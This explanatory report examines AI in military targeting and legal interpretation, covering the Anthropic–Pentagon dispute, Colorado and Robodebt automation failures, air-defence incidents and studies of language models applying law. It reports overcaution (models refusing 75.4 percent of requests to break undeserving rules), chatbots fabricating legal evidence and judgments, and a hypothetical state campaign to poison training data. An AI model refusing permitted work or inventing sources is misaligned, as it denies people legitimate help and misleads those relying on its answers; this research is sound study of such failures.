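The definitions are also in dispute. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is and that the Pentagon should update its definitions. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain of software, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which could matter more than any change to the senior review. The 2023 directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, so it is debatable how far it applies to a separate program that only recommends targets.

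### Orders and punishment

Rules of engagement are the quickest way for a state to control how its forces use software, because a government can change them overnight. They can also be stricter than the law. A government could forbid its troops to attack anyone on the basis of a score from the software alone, and engineers could build the same restriction into the software. But a government can relax the rules just as quickly, as Israel did within hours of the Hamas attack.

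A commander who orders an unlawful strike is responsible for it. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, she may also be guilty of her subordinates' crimes. The statute of the International Criminal Court applies this doctrine to a military commander who knew, or should have known, that her forces were committing crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. If analysts realise that their software is flagging rescue workers but approve strikes on them anyway, a commander who learns of this and does nothing could be convicted along with the analysts.

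The doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and an analyst who honestly trusted a bad score may not have. In that case the commander would not be liable under it, although she could still be disciplined for negligence.

Defenders of existing law can point out that the state remains responsible even when no individual is guilty. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". A claimant would not need to prove any officer had a criminal state of mind. But the families of patients killed in the clinic would struggle to find a court that could hear their claim, and international courts generally need a state's consent before they can judge it. The law leaves a smaller gap in responsibility than critics sometimes suggest, but it does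 little to ensure that victims or their families receive compensation.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

If states decide what the law means, a company that supplies them with AI presumably should not decide this. Anthropic had a bitter dispute over this in 2026 with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (DoW).

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, or change or shut down a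 model once the military had it.

In autumn 2025, during negotiations over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but refused to drop the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

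The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, though some had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, as the company explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), so it had to challenge the designation in two courts.

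Anthropic won in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair process. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and was arguing only that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin noted that on 4 March, after the designation, a senior Pentagon official was still emailing Amodei about contract language, writing "we are very close here".

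In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued, and on 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar its use in defence work.

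On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse wrote that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

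Other companies were more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract would have to include the "any lawful use" provision if officials followed Hegseth's January order. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. A technical safeguard that blocked requests as users made them could restrict the military more than Anthropic's terms did, depending on which requests it blocked and whether the Pentagon could turn it off.

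### Who decides what "lawful" means

The government's argument is partly about democracy. Voters can replace a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. CGTN (2026) reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said authority over military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the risk had increased when the company insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law".

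There is also a practical argument for state control. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the prohibitions. Officers would understandably object to calling a supplier during a missile attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms, but a supplier that grants exceptions case by case would have some say over operations, whatever it intended.

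Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and neither of its refusals depended on a different reading of the law of war. It opposed lethal autonomous warfare because it did not think Claude was reliable enough. A helicopter manufacturer that sets a maximum load similarly limits what an army can do without interpreting any treaty. The surveillance prohibition is less like a load limit, because Anthropic argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In effect, it wanted a contract to fill a gap in the law, and the government could reasonably reply that this was Congress's job.

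Still, refusing to supply a product does not overrule the government's legal judgment. The Pentagon could buy from someone else, as Lin emphasised, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. A refusal would have more force if every capable supplier also refused, or if a model stopped working in the middle of an operation. Katsas was concerned about a model that would not perform tasks the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary", a wording that leaves the Pentagon to interpret the contract as well.

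The main objection to "any lawful use" is that it means little if the user alone decides what is lawful. The Pentagon's manual reversed its position on the doubt rule in 2023, so the same contract wording could have covered a strike on the van before the change but not after it. The Pentagon could also change its position back.

For surveillance inside the United States, courts can sometimes bind the government to their interpretation of "lawful". They rarely do this for attacks abroad, and wartime makes them more cautious even about contracts. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation partly because it did not want "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. In May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth's decision at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic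 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Defenders of state control can answer that the same is true of everything an army buys. Nobody expects a company that makes artillery shells to approve the targets. If the Pentagon misreads the law, Congress, allies and military courts should correct it, because a company has no better claim to interpret the law and may have commercial reasons for its reading. A different supplier might also impose terms that Anthropic's supporters would hate. This is a good argument against letting companies interpret the law of war, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon's interpretation gets enough scrutiny.

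The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into a general policy. According to Small Wars Journal, it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, and to prevent suppliers from disabling important systems without federal approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the termination rule as covering AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum also makes commanders at every level personally accountable for how their forces use AI. This places accountability within the chain of command, not with outside regulators, according to the introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations.

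### Proof before deployment

*Testing the Limits* is by Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, the legal scholar who studies how numbers affect proportionality judgements. They argue that the dispute over Anthropic's prohibitions distracted people from a more important problem: a company can gain a reputation for responsibility by refusing to support fully autonomous weapons while its models help people choose targets at great speed. The United States said such systems generated about 1,000 targets a day in the war with Iran, and it struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

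At present, critics usually have to find evidence of harm after an attack, often without access to the software or the records. Shoker and Dorsey want the state instead to show before deployment, in a way that others can verify, that its use of a system complies with the law. The test would have to cover the model together with the data, screens, staff and command structure, at the speed at which they all work, because a model that does well on an exam may do badly when an officer has a few seconds to check each answer. AI companies' standard safety tests do not cover the law of war or military decision support.

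An army could object that nobody makes a human targeting team prove in advance that it will comply with the law. Delaying a useful tool may also leave soldiers with a worse one, and no exercise can fully reproduce a war against an enemy who adapts. These are reasons to set a realistic standard of proof, perhaps by comparing the system with the team it would replace. They are weaker reasons for having no standard, since the same software may influence thousands of strikes before anyone discovers a fault.

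Without a new treaty, a state that followed Goussac and Liivoja's advice could require this kind of evidence in its weapons review. Independent oversight is the harder demand, because a government that only has to satisfy its own lawyers still judges its own compliance. An inspector with a security clearance could see more than the public, but someone would have to appoint her and protect her from dismissal.

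Shoker and Dorsey agree with Ezekannagha that better technology can raise the standard of care. If software makes it feasible to find a clinic not shown on an older map, the duty to take feasible precautions may require the attacker to use that software. An army that buys faster targeting software without improving its knowledge of where civilians are would then be easier to criticise under existing law.

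### Fewer people to apply the law

Existing law depends on people who know it and can tell commanders when they are wrong. The United States has been reducing its capacity for such advice while expanding its use of AI. Shoker and Dorsey report that during the war with Iran, Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the Judge Advocate General's Corps, the military's lawyers. He had already removed several of its most senior members.

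The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office that helps commanders reduce civilian harm, had roughly 40 staff in January 2025 and nine at the end of the year, according to the Pentagon's report to Congress. That is a reduction of nearly four-fifths, though Shoker and Dorsey describe it as about two-thirds. The Pentagon also cut or reorganised related programmes elsewhere.

The same Pentagon report suggests that software can make up for some of this. It credits the centre with developing a "civilian environment layer" for Maven, and describes an AI assistant that cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise. That could free the remaining staff to examine more targets, but only if the information is still accurate. Shoker and Dorsey point out that saving time does not necessarily reduce harm. They also ask why the Pentagon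 was not already using these tools if they protect civilians. The monitoring group Airwars counted nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war, but that figure does not show what part AI played or how many people would have died without it.

Hegseth has described safety and legal practices as "operational risks", and his supporters can argue that too many layers of approval endanger soldiers. They can also argue that a commander who knows the rules and will be held responsible for breaking them needs fewer advisers. But the commander watching the van has only minutes to decide, and an adviser who knows what the manual now requires in cases of doubt could prevent a mistake that later punishment could not undo.

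A more careful defender could regard the cuts as a mistake and still prefer existing law, because a treaty would also depend on military lawyers to explain it and on governments to enforce it. A state that ignores its lawyers might ignore a ban too. However, soldiers can obey a flat ban on a type of weapon without a lawyer's help, while a standard like "excessive" is harder to apply without one. The case for relying on standards alone therefore weakens as an army loses lawyers.

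## Does applying a rule by machine amount to making one?

The first disagreement among the three positions is whether software that applies a rule also helps to make it. People who rely on existing law assume that states decide what the law means and that software only carries out what they decide. But if software settles part of the meaning before any government has considered it, a government that promises to follow the law may in practice be following its software's interpretation.

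The clearest evidence comes from welfare offices, because the law, the program's results and the mistakes all became public there. The two best-documented systems used fixed instructions rather than machine learning, which makes it easier to see how a rule can change when it is translated into code.

### Nine hundred rules in Colorado

In September 2004 Colorado began using a computer system to decide who qualified for food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Programmers had to translate federal and state law into code. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Citron, reports that by April 2007 they had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system.

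One of them refused Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer if their income or assets exceeded limits that appeared in no federal or state law. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. Claimants and their lawyers noticed that people who plainly qualified were losing their benefits, and they took the state to court.

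A programmer who misreads a rule gets it wrong for everyone in the state, while a caseworker who misremembers it affects only her own clients. Citron argued that such changes to the rules amounted to new policy. An American agency normally has to publish a draft of a new rule and let the public comment before adopting it. This didn't happen with the income limit for cancer patients because nobody in authority knew they were adopting one.

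The Colorado mistranslations were bugs, but people could identify them as bugs because the law was clear. Anyone could compare the code with the statute and see that the statute contained no such limit. If a programmer translates "excessive" into a number, Additional Protocol I has no figure to compare it with. A mistranslation of a vague standard could therefore last longer than the ones in Colorado, and people might never agree that it was a mistake.

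### Dividing by 26 in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one wrong rule to a very large number of people. The law based unemployment and student benefits on what a person earned each fortnight. From 2015 the government compared the earnings people had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If it had no fortnightly records for someone, it divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as that person's income for every fortnight.

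Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. The tax office's figure for the year is $13,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $500 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden $500 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (the real formula was more complicated), she appears to have been overpaid $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in total, though she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and people who claim benefits for part of a year usually don't have them.

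Officials had used averaging before, but on a smaller scale and with more checking by staff. Automation removed most of the checks and left recipients to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way did not comply with the legislation. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so the question did not reach a higher court. The government continued to average other people's incomes, and stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019. That month it also conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared her debt invalid.

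By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

For more than four years, Robodebt's working rule for what many Australians had earned was "divide by 26", although Parliament had enacted a different rule. The case also shows that a rule in software can last for reasons that have little to do with software. Engineers could have switched off the averaging at any time, but the people in charge did not tell them to, even after a tribunal member explained what was wrong with it.

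### Six seconds to object

People whom software selects for attack cannot appeal to a tribunal, so finding out whether the same thing happens in war requires another kind of evidence. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, political scientists at the University of Southern Denmark, look for it in how armed forces design weapons and train people to use them.

Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, use the word "norm" for any shared sense of what is appropriate, whether or not it is law. They distinguish fundamental norms, such as human rights, from procedural ones, which concern what works within an organisation. States usually debate fundamental norms in public, but procedural norms can develop without any debate, as engineers and soldiers settle into routines. Bode and Huelss argue that these routines can then change what the fundamental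 norms mean in practice. If crews routinely have a few seconds to veto a machine's choice of target, a few seconds may come to seem like enough human control. Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, call this "silent norm-making".

Their main evidence is air defence, where armed forces have used automatic targeting for decades. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air-defence systems, which at least sixty states have operated. In automatic mode, several of the short-range systems reportedly need only about six seconds to engage a target after detecting it. As manufacturers updated the systems, the operator's job changed from actively controlling the weapon to supervising it. Bode and Watts argue that experts recognised the problems this caused, but that armed forces made small changes and never seriously reconsidered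 whether to keep adding automation.

One of the disasters they studied took place in July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had automatically given the airliner a new track number, and the old number now belonged to an American plane landing on an aircraft carrier. The captain did not know about the change, and his crew told him that the airliner was descending towards the ship when it was climbing. He fired about four minutes after the airliner first appeared on the radar.

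This is good evidence that complicated software can confuse a crew, but weaker evidence that the software set a standard. The United States had loosened its rules of engagement in the Gulf the year before, after an Iraqi attack on USS Stark killed 37 sailors. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same radar data as the Vincennes but no Aegis system, and its captain did not fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane.

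The American Patriot missile system is a better example. Its software classifies an object in the air partly by how it flies. If the criteria are too narrow, it will miss real missiles, and if they are too broad, it will mistake other things for missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, covered many types from around the world, not just those that Iraq was known to have. A British Tornado jet met the criteria and did not respond to an electronic request to identify itself. The Patriot crew, whom the army had trained to trust the system, had about a minute to decide and shot the jet down. Nine days later, Patriots shot down an American F-18. These two incidents, out of 11 Patriot engagements in that campaign, killed three airmen.

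Here the criteria did work like a rule. They fixed in advance what counted as an enemy missile for every crew that used them, and the crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the result. But they were not very hard to overrule. After the shootdowns, new rules of engagement required Patriot crews to get specific permission from air force controllers before firing. The delay in effect kept crews from using the Patriot against ballistic missiles. The weaknesses had lasted longer. Exercises had repeatedly shown that the system for telling friend from foe performed poorly, and a Pentagon advisory board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

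Bode and Watts acknowledge that their catalogue is only indicative. It relies on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and they usually could not find out which rules of engagement the crews followed. They chose their detailed cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often crews used these systems well. The speed of missiles is a simpler explanation for the six seconds. A navy may accept six seconds because the alternative is losing the ship, without believing that is enough time to judge a van beside a clinic.

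To show that a norm has formed, Bode and Huelss need evidence that people now treat this level of control as acceptable elsewhere. They have some from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where certain states describe existing air-defence systems as acceptable "legacy" weapons and want to discuss only fully autonomous ones. If these states succeed, decades of practice will have set the minimum level of control from which any treaty starts. But this stage of the norm-making is not silent, because these states are defending the practice openly and other states can answer them.

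### Rules that change with every update

Air-defence software stays the same for long enough to study, but engineers keep changing newer targeting software while armies use it. In *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War* (2026), the international law researcher Klaudia Klonowska examines this practice, drawing on interviews with American and Dutch military practitioners. She calls the continual retraining and adjusting of AI models "tinkering" and argues that it shapes legal norms as well as software.

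Tinkering is necessary because training data rarely match a real battlefield. The weather changes, the enemy adapts, and a model that recognised vehicles well in one region performs badly in another. So software engineers work close to the front and fix problems as they appear.

Suppose a model that labels vehicles as military transport keeps missing vans that carry shells. Engineers add pictures of loaded vans to its training data, and the retrained model flags twice as many vans, including some bakery vans. If crews accept the new flags as readily as the old ones, they will treat vans as military objectives on weaker evidence than before, even though no officer decided that weaker evidence was enough.

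Something similar can happen with confidence scores, which indicate how likely a model's output is to be right. Klonowska found that armed forces struggle to interpret these scores and that users often find them frustrating. Some have experimented with setting a threshold in advance to make users less likely to reject the system. The threshold is meant to make the software easier to use, but if it determines which vehicles a commander sees as likely targets, it also affects how she applies the doubt rule. Klonowska warns that a score does not translate directly into legal doubt, because its meaning depends on how well the system works in the current conditions. For example, a score of 82 may be much more reliable on a clear day than in the rain.

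Her larger claim is that what counts as reasonable for the "reasonable military commander" depends partly on what other commanders do and what information they have. If they all come to rely on a system with known flaws, relying on it may start to look reasonable. The Lieber Institute's *Designing for Reasonableness* also argues that decision-support systems significantly reshape what counts as a reasonable military decision. This need not weaken the law. Klonowska notes that software which predicts an attack's indirect effects could widen the range of harm a reasonable commander has to consider.

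The interviews are good evidence that engineers and soldiers work in this way. It is much harder to show that commanders' idea of what is reasonable has changed as a result. A good test would give commanders the same cases before and after a year of using a system, to see whether they came to accept more doubt or more civilian harm. The public evidence on Lavender, including an officer's account of how its threshold moved, concerns what an army did and does not show whether anyone's understanding of the law changed.

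Constant updates also make entrenchment harder to judge. Engineers can reverse a change in an afternoon, so in one sense nothing is entrenched, but frequent changes make the software harder for everyone else to challenge. Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam that armed forces usually cannot test updated systems adequately. An investigator arriving months after a strike would also need to know which version the crew was using, whereas critics of the US Law of War Manual knew which edition they were objecting to.

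### Asking a chatbot what the law is

Software could also affect the law when people use it to find out what the law already is. Customary international law is particularly exposed to this because it has no official text. To find out whether a customary rule exists, a lawyer has to survey the conduct and legal views of many states. This is slow, while a chatbot will answer in seconds.

In 2025, Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, two American professors of international law, asked ChatGPT and Meta AI about customary international law. Their questions took less than forty minutes in total and produced more than forty pages of answers. The chatbots did well on the main points, correctly saying that custom forbids torture, does not forbid the death penalty, and does not entitle states to a territorial sea of fifteen nautical miles.

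The chatbots did much worse when asked for evidence. According to ChatGPT, several states, including Australia, had objected to Peru's claim to a territorial sea of 200 nautical miles. When Deeks and Hollis asked for proof of Australia's objection, ChatGPT offered sources that showed only that Australia claimed twelve miles for itself. When they pressed it further, it replied that it had no evidence of an objection. This was a serious mistake because lawyers work out what custom is partly from states' objections, and a lawyer who believed the answer would have attributed one to Australia without evidence.

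The chatbots made other errors of this kind. When Deeks and Hollis asked how states in Africa, Asia and Latin America viewed a rule on responsibility for armed groups, ChatGPT cited one report for all of them. The report was about the rights of gay, bisexual and transgender people in Africa and contained no evidence of those states' views on the rule. Meta AI invented a judgment of the International Court of Justice on the death penalty. The two chatbots also disagreed about whether the United States had objected consistently enough to one approach to treaty reservations to be exempt from it.

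When asked about its method, ChatGPT replied that it looked for state practice and states' belief in a legal duty, as the textbooks require. In a separate conversation, it said it predicted likely words from patterns in its training data. Neither reply is strong evidence of how it works, since a chatbot generates descriptions of itself the same way it generates its other answers. But a user who saw only the first reply could easily think somebody had checked the sources.

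Deeks and Hollis worry that people will gradually come to treat such answers as the law. Better chatbots might make this more likely, because someone who has received fifty correct answers is less likely to check the fifty-first. They also suspect a model gives more weight to views that appear often in its training data than to the views that count most in law. Campaign groups and academics publish far more about human rights than foreign ministries do, so the answers may lean towards their views. Deeks and Hollis say they have no data to prove this.

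If they are right, governments have a reason to put their preferred readings into the data. A state that disliked the presumption of civilian status could fund hundreds of web pages asserting, as the US manual did until 2023, that no such presumption exists in customary law. It would not have to persuade any other government if enough military lawyers in other countries later asked a chatbot about the presumption.

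States have always tried to spread their views of the law, and there is nothing wrong with publishing them. The danger is greater when readers can't tell whether an answer reflects the views of fifty governments or fifty copies of one government's article. Deeks and Hollis did not test whether such a campaign would work, so for now this is a plausible prediction and much weaker evidence than the records from Colorado and Australia. A model that showed its sources accurately would also make such a campaign easier to detect.

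### From output to law

A lawyer could object that none of this is law-making. When a court decides a case, later courts may have to follow its reasoning. A targeting program's output about one van creates no obligation to treat the next van the same way.

Software can produce uniform results without relying on precedent. Every van with the same data will get the same score as long as the army uses the same version and settings. In some ways this constrains the outcome more than a precedent does. A judge can decide that a new case differs from the old one for a reason nobody had considered, whereas a scoring program can account for a difference only if it appears in the data. Chatbots are less uniform, since they may answer the same question differently on different days.

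Another objection is that a habit becomes customary law only if states also believe that the law requires or allows it. Bode and Huelss accept this, and concede that even American drone strikes, which are far better known than most targeting software, fall well short of the requirements for customary law. Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, therefore distinguishes the legal order from a wider "normative order", which includes whatever states and armed forces have come to regard as normal. She argues that practices can change the normative order without changing the legal order, and that law may restrain states less as the two diverge.

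A machine's output cannot by itself count towards customary international law, because a program is not a state and has no beliefs about the law. A state's use of the output can count as state practice. According to the UN International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on identifying custom, other states must know about a practice before it can contribute. A secret threshold of 80 percent therefore contributes nothing, however many strikes it influences. If a government announced the threshold and defended it as lawful, that would be evidence of its legal view. If other governments knew about it and had reason to object, their silence might eventually count as acceptance.

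Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the way states apply a treaty can also affect its interpretation, but only if their practice shows that the parties agree on what it means. A threshold that only one army knows about cannot show agreement. Secrecy keeps the threshold from influencing the formal law, but it also stops other states from objecting, so the threshold can go on governing that army's attacks.

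Chatbots could influence custom more directly. Suppose a foreign ministry's lawyer asks one whether a rule is customary, accepts a wrong answer, and puts it into the ministry's official position. The published position is then real evidence of what that state believes, even though the belief began with a chatbot's mistake. Deeks and Hollis do not report any case of this happening. It would take many states to change a customary rule, but many states might be using the same few chatbots.

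Human lawyers have also long done something like this. Gunneflo and Noll (2023), in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, treat written commentaries on the law of war as an "analogue form of decision support". They argue that proportionality has grown from part of particular rules into a general way of seeking compromise, "remaking rules by stealth". If they are right, the meaning of the law was shifting without a treaty conference before anyone used AI. However, another lawyer can read a commentary, see who wrote it and publish a reply, which is difficult to do with a setting in a classified program.

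### Finding the rule-maker

Someone usually decides what software should do, even if the software then settles what a rule means in practice. In Colorado, programmers wrote the incorrect rules, mostly by mistake. In Australia, officials and ministers chose averaging and kept it. In both cases, computers gave far more power to rules that people had made.

The people who make a military system's rules may be far from the battlefield. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines the Vincennes and Patriot disasters, a 2017 collision involving the destroyer USS McCain, and the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. It concludes that decisions by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to how software contributed to the risk of accidents. The contractors who wrote the Patriot's software were poorly connected with the soldiers who would use it. A crew with a minute to decide could not correct choices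 others had made years earlier.

Klonowska similarly concludes that AI shifts authority towards those who design and program it. Many of these designers work for companies, which matters for the view that states should control the law's meaning. A vendor's engineer who chooses the training pictures may have more influence over which vans an army attacks than a vendor's lawyer who argues over the contract. The engineer may not realise that the choice has legal significance.

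Commanders also have a lot of influence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the army's use of the Patriot with the navy's use of Aegis and finds that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. If the same software leads to different results under different orders, the orders are part of the rule. Bode herself does not think the machines are in charge. In *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026), she says policymakers and designers need to realise they are "actors in this process".

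A machine that applies a rule is in effect making one if its interpretation has reach (it governs many cases), uptake (people follow it) and entrenchment (it is hard to contest or reverse). Not all of the examples considered here pass these tests.

| Case | Reach | Uptake | Entrenchment | Who set the working rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | All applicants to whom an incorrect rule applied | High, because the system made the decisions | More than two years for some errors | Programmers, mostly by mistake |
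| Robodebt | About 433,000 people | High, with few checks by staff | More than four years, despite a tribunal ruling | Officials and ministers |
| Patriot's missile criteria | Every crew using them | Strong in the Tornado case, otherwise unclear | Weaknesses persisted, but new orders soon limited their effect | Designers, contractors and procurement officials |
| Constantly updated targeting software | Everyone using the same version | Poorly documented | Easy for engineers to change, hard for outsiders to challenge | Engineers and the commanders they work with |
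| Chatbots on customary law | Potentially every lawyer who asks | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear, since the training data, the company and the question all matter |

Colorado and Robodebt were clearly cases of de facto rule-making. The Patriot's criteria probably also amounted to rule-making until the new orders. The case against constantly updated targeting software depends on how closely people check its output, and the case against chatbots still rests mostly on predictions.

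There is no good evidence in any of the five that a machine, rather than the people behind it, made the rule. Showing that would require finding a line between lawful and unlawful targets that people followed but nobody had chosen. A single result that surprised the software's makers would not be enough, because it would just be an error.

An army could test by experiment whether a model was only applying its instructions or adding to them. Before training, officers and engineers would write down which vans they wanted the model to flag as military objectives. They would then train several models on the same data with the same instructions and show them all the same new pictures. If the models agreed about vans full of soldiers but disagreed about vans with crates under a tarpaulin, the instructions would have settled the first case but not the second. Whether a van with crates was flagged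 would then depend on which model the army happened to use. If crews followed that model for months, and instructors began to teach recruits that its classifications were the meaning of "military objective", it would be fair to say that the machine had made a rule.

The state would still be responsible for the attacks, and its officers would still have chosen to use the model. But the answer affects where a lawyer should look for the problem. If officials chose the rule, as in Robodebt, there should be a memo, an order or a meeting that a court or an inquiry can examine. If nobody chose it, the rule may not appear in any order the army issued, and the lawyer would have to test the software instead.

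## How well do AI models apply legal standards?

The case for letting machines apply the law, and part of the case for a ban, depend on how well machines can do it. Researchers have tested large language models on illegal requests, court cases and simulated battles. The best models do very well where the law gives a clear answer. It is much harder to measure how well they apply words like "excessive", because lawyers do not agree on the right answers.

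### Refusing an obvious crime

The easiest test is whether a model will help with a plain violation. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) notes that leading models reliably refuse to help make weapons, exploit people or commit fraud.

A model that refused every request would also pass such a test, but it would be useless to a commander with a lawful target. A fuller test would include lawful requests that sound alarming, to check that the model still answers them.

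Judging proportionality is a different skill from recognizing a manifestly unlawful order, because the wording of a request rarely shows whether an attack is proportionate. A request for help killing the patients in a clinic is always illegal, but a strike on a van carrying shells may be lawful at noon and unlawful ten minutes later, when a bus full of patients pulls up beside it. The model has to notice which facts matter, estimate the harm, weigh it against the value of destroying the shells, and sometimes approve the strike. A law-following AI would need this skill to refuse orders whose illegality is less obvious.

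Models can also recognise a good reason for breaking a rule and still refuse to help. Pattison and colleagues assembled 1,290 requests for help with breaking rules. Most of the rules did not deserve obedience, because they were unjust or absurd, had no legitimate authority behind them, or allowed for an exception. One request came from a journalist under an authoritarian government's censorship. Across 18 versions of recent models, the models refused 75.4 percent of requests to break rules that did not deserve obedience. In 57.5 percent of cases the model engaged with the reason for breaking the rule, but this often made no difference to whether it helped.

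Few of these requests concerned the military, and another AI model graded the answers. But a targeting assistant that behaved the same way might correctly explain why a strike was lawful and then decline to help plan it, so its refusals would be poor evidence of how well it could judge what the law allows.

### A war-crimes appeal and a car crash

Court cases are a better test of legal reasoning, and researchers can compare a model's decisions with those of real judges. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn.

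Spamann and Klöhn based the appeal on a real one at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army, had supplied Bosnian Serb forces that committed crimes against Muslim civilians. The main legal question was whether he could be guilty of aiding those crimes if he had not "specifically directed" his support towards them.

Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the judges received a precedent that required specific direction, which favoured acquittal, and the rest received one that did not, which favoured conviction. The defendant was one of two fictional officers, who differed in ways that had no bearing on guilt. One deeply regretted the violence and went on to work for reconciliation, while the other mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

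The judges tended to favour the sympathetic officer and gave the precedent less weight than the law required. GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of the officer's character, much as law students had done in a second experiment. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports that GPT-4o still did this when asked to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even when told to consider sympathy. Its answers acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Most of the other models tested behaved the same way.

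Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested newer models on a more ordinary dispute. A woman is badly injured in a car that her friend is driving, and a court sets her damages for things like pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law does not, so $500,000 depends on which state's law applies. In some versions the court sits in Wyoming, where a rule tells it to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it sits in South Dakota, where a standard tells it to use the law of whichever state has the "most significant relationship" with the dispute.

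GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case gave it 52 percent of the time. The only models that did worse than the judges were older ones without built-in reasoning, and the difference was slight.

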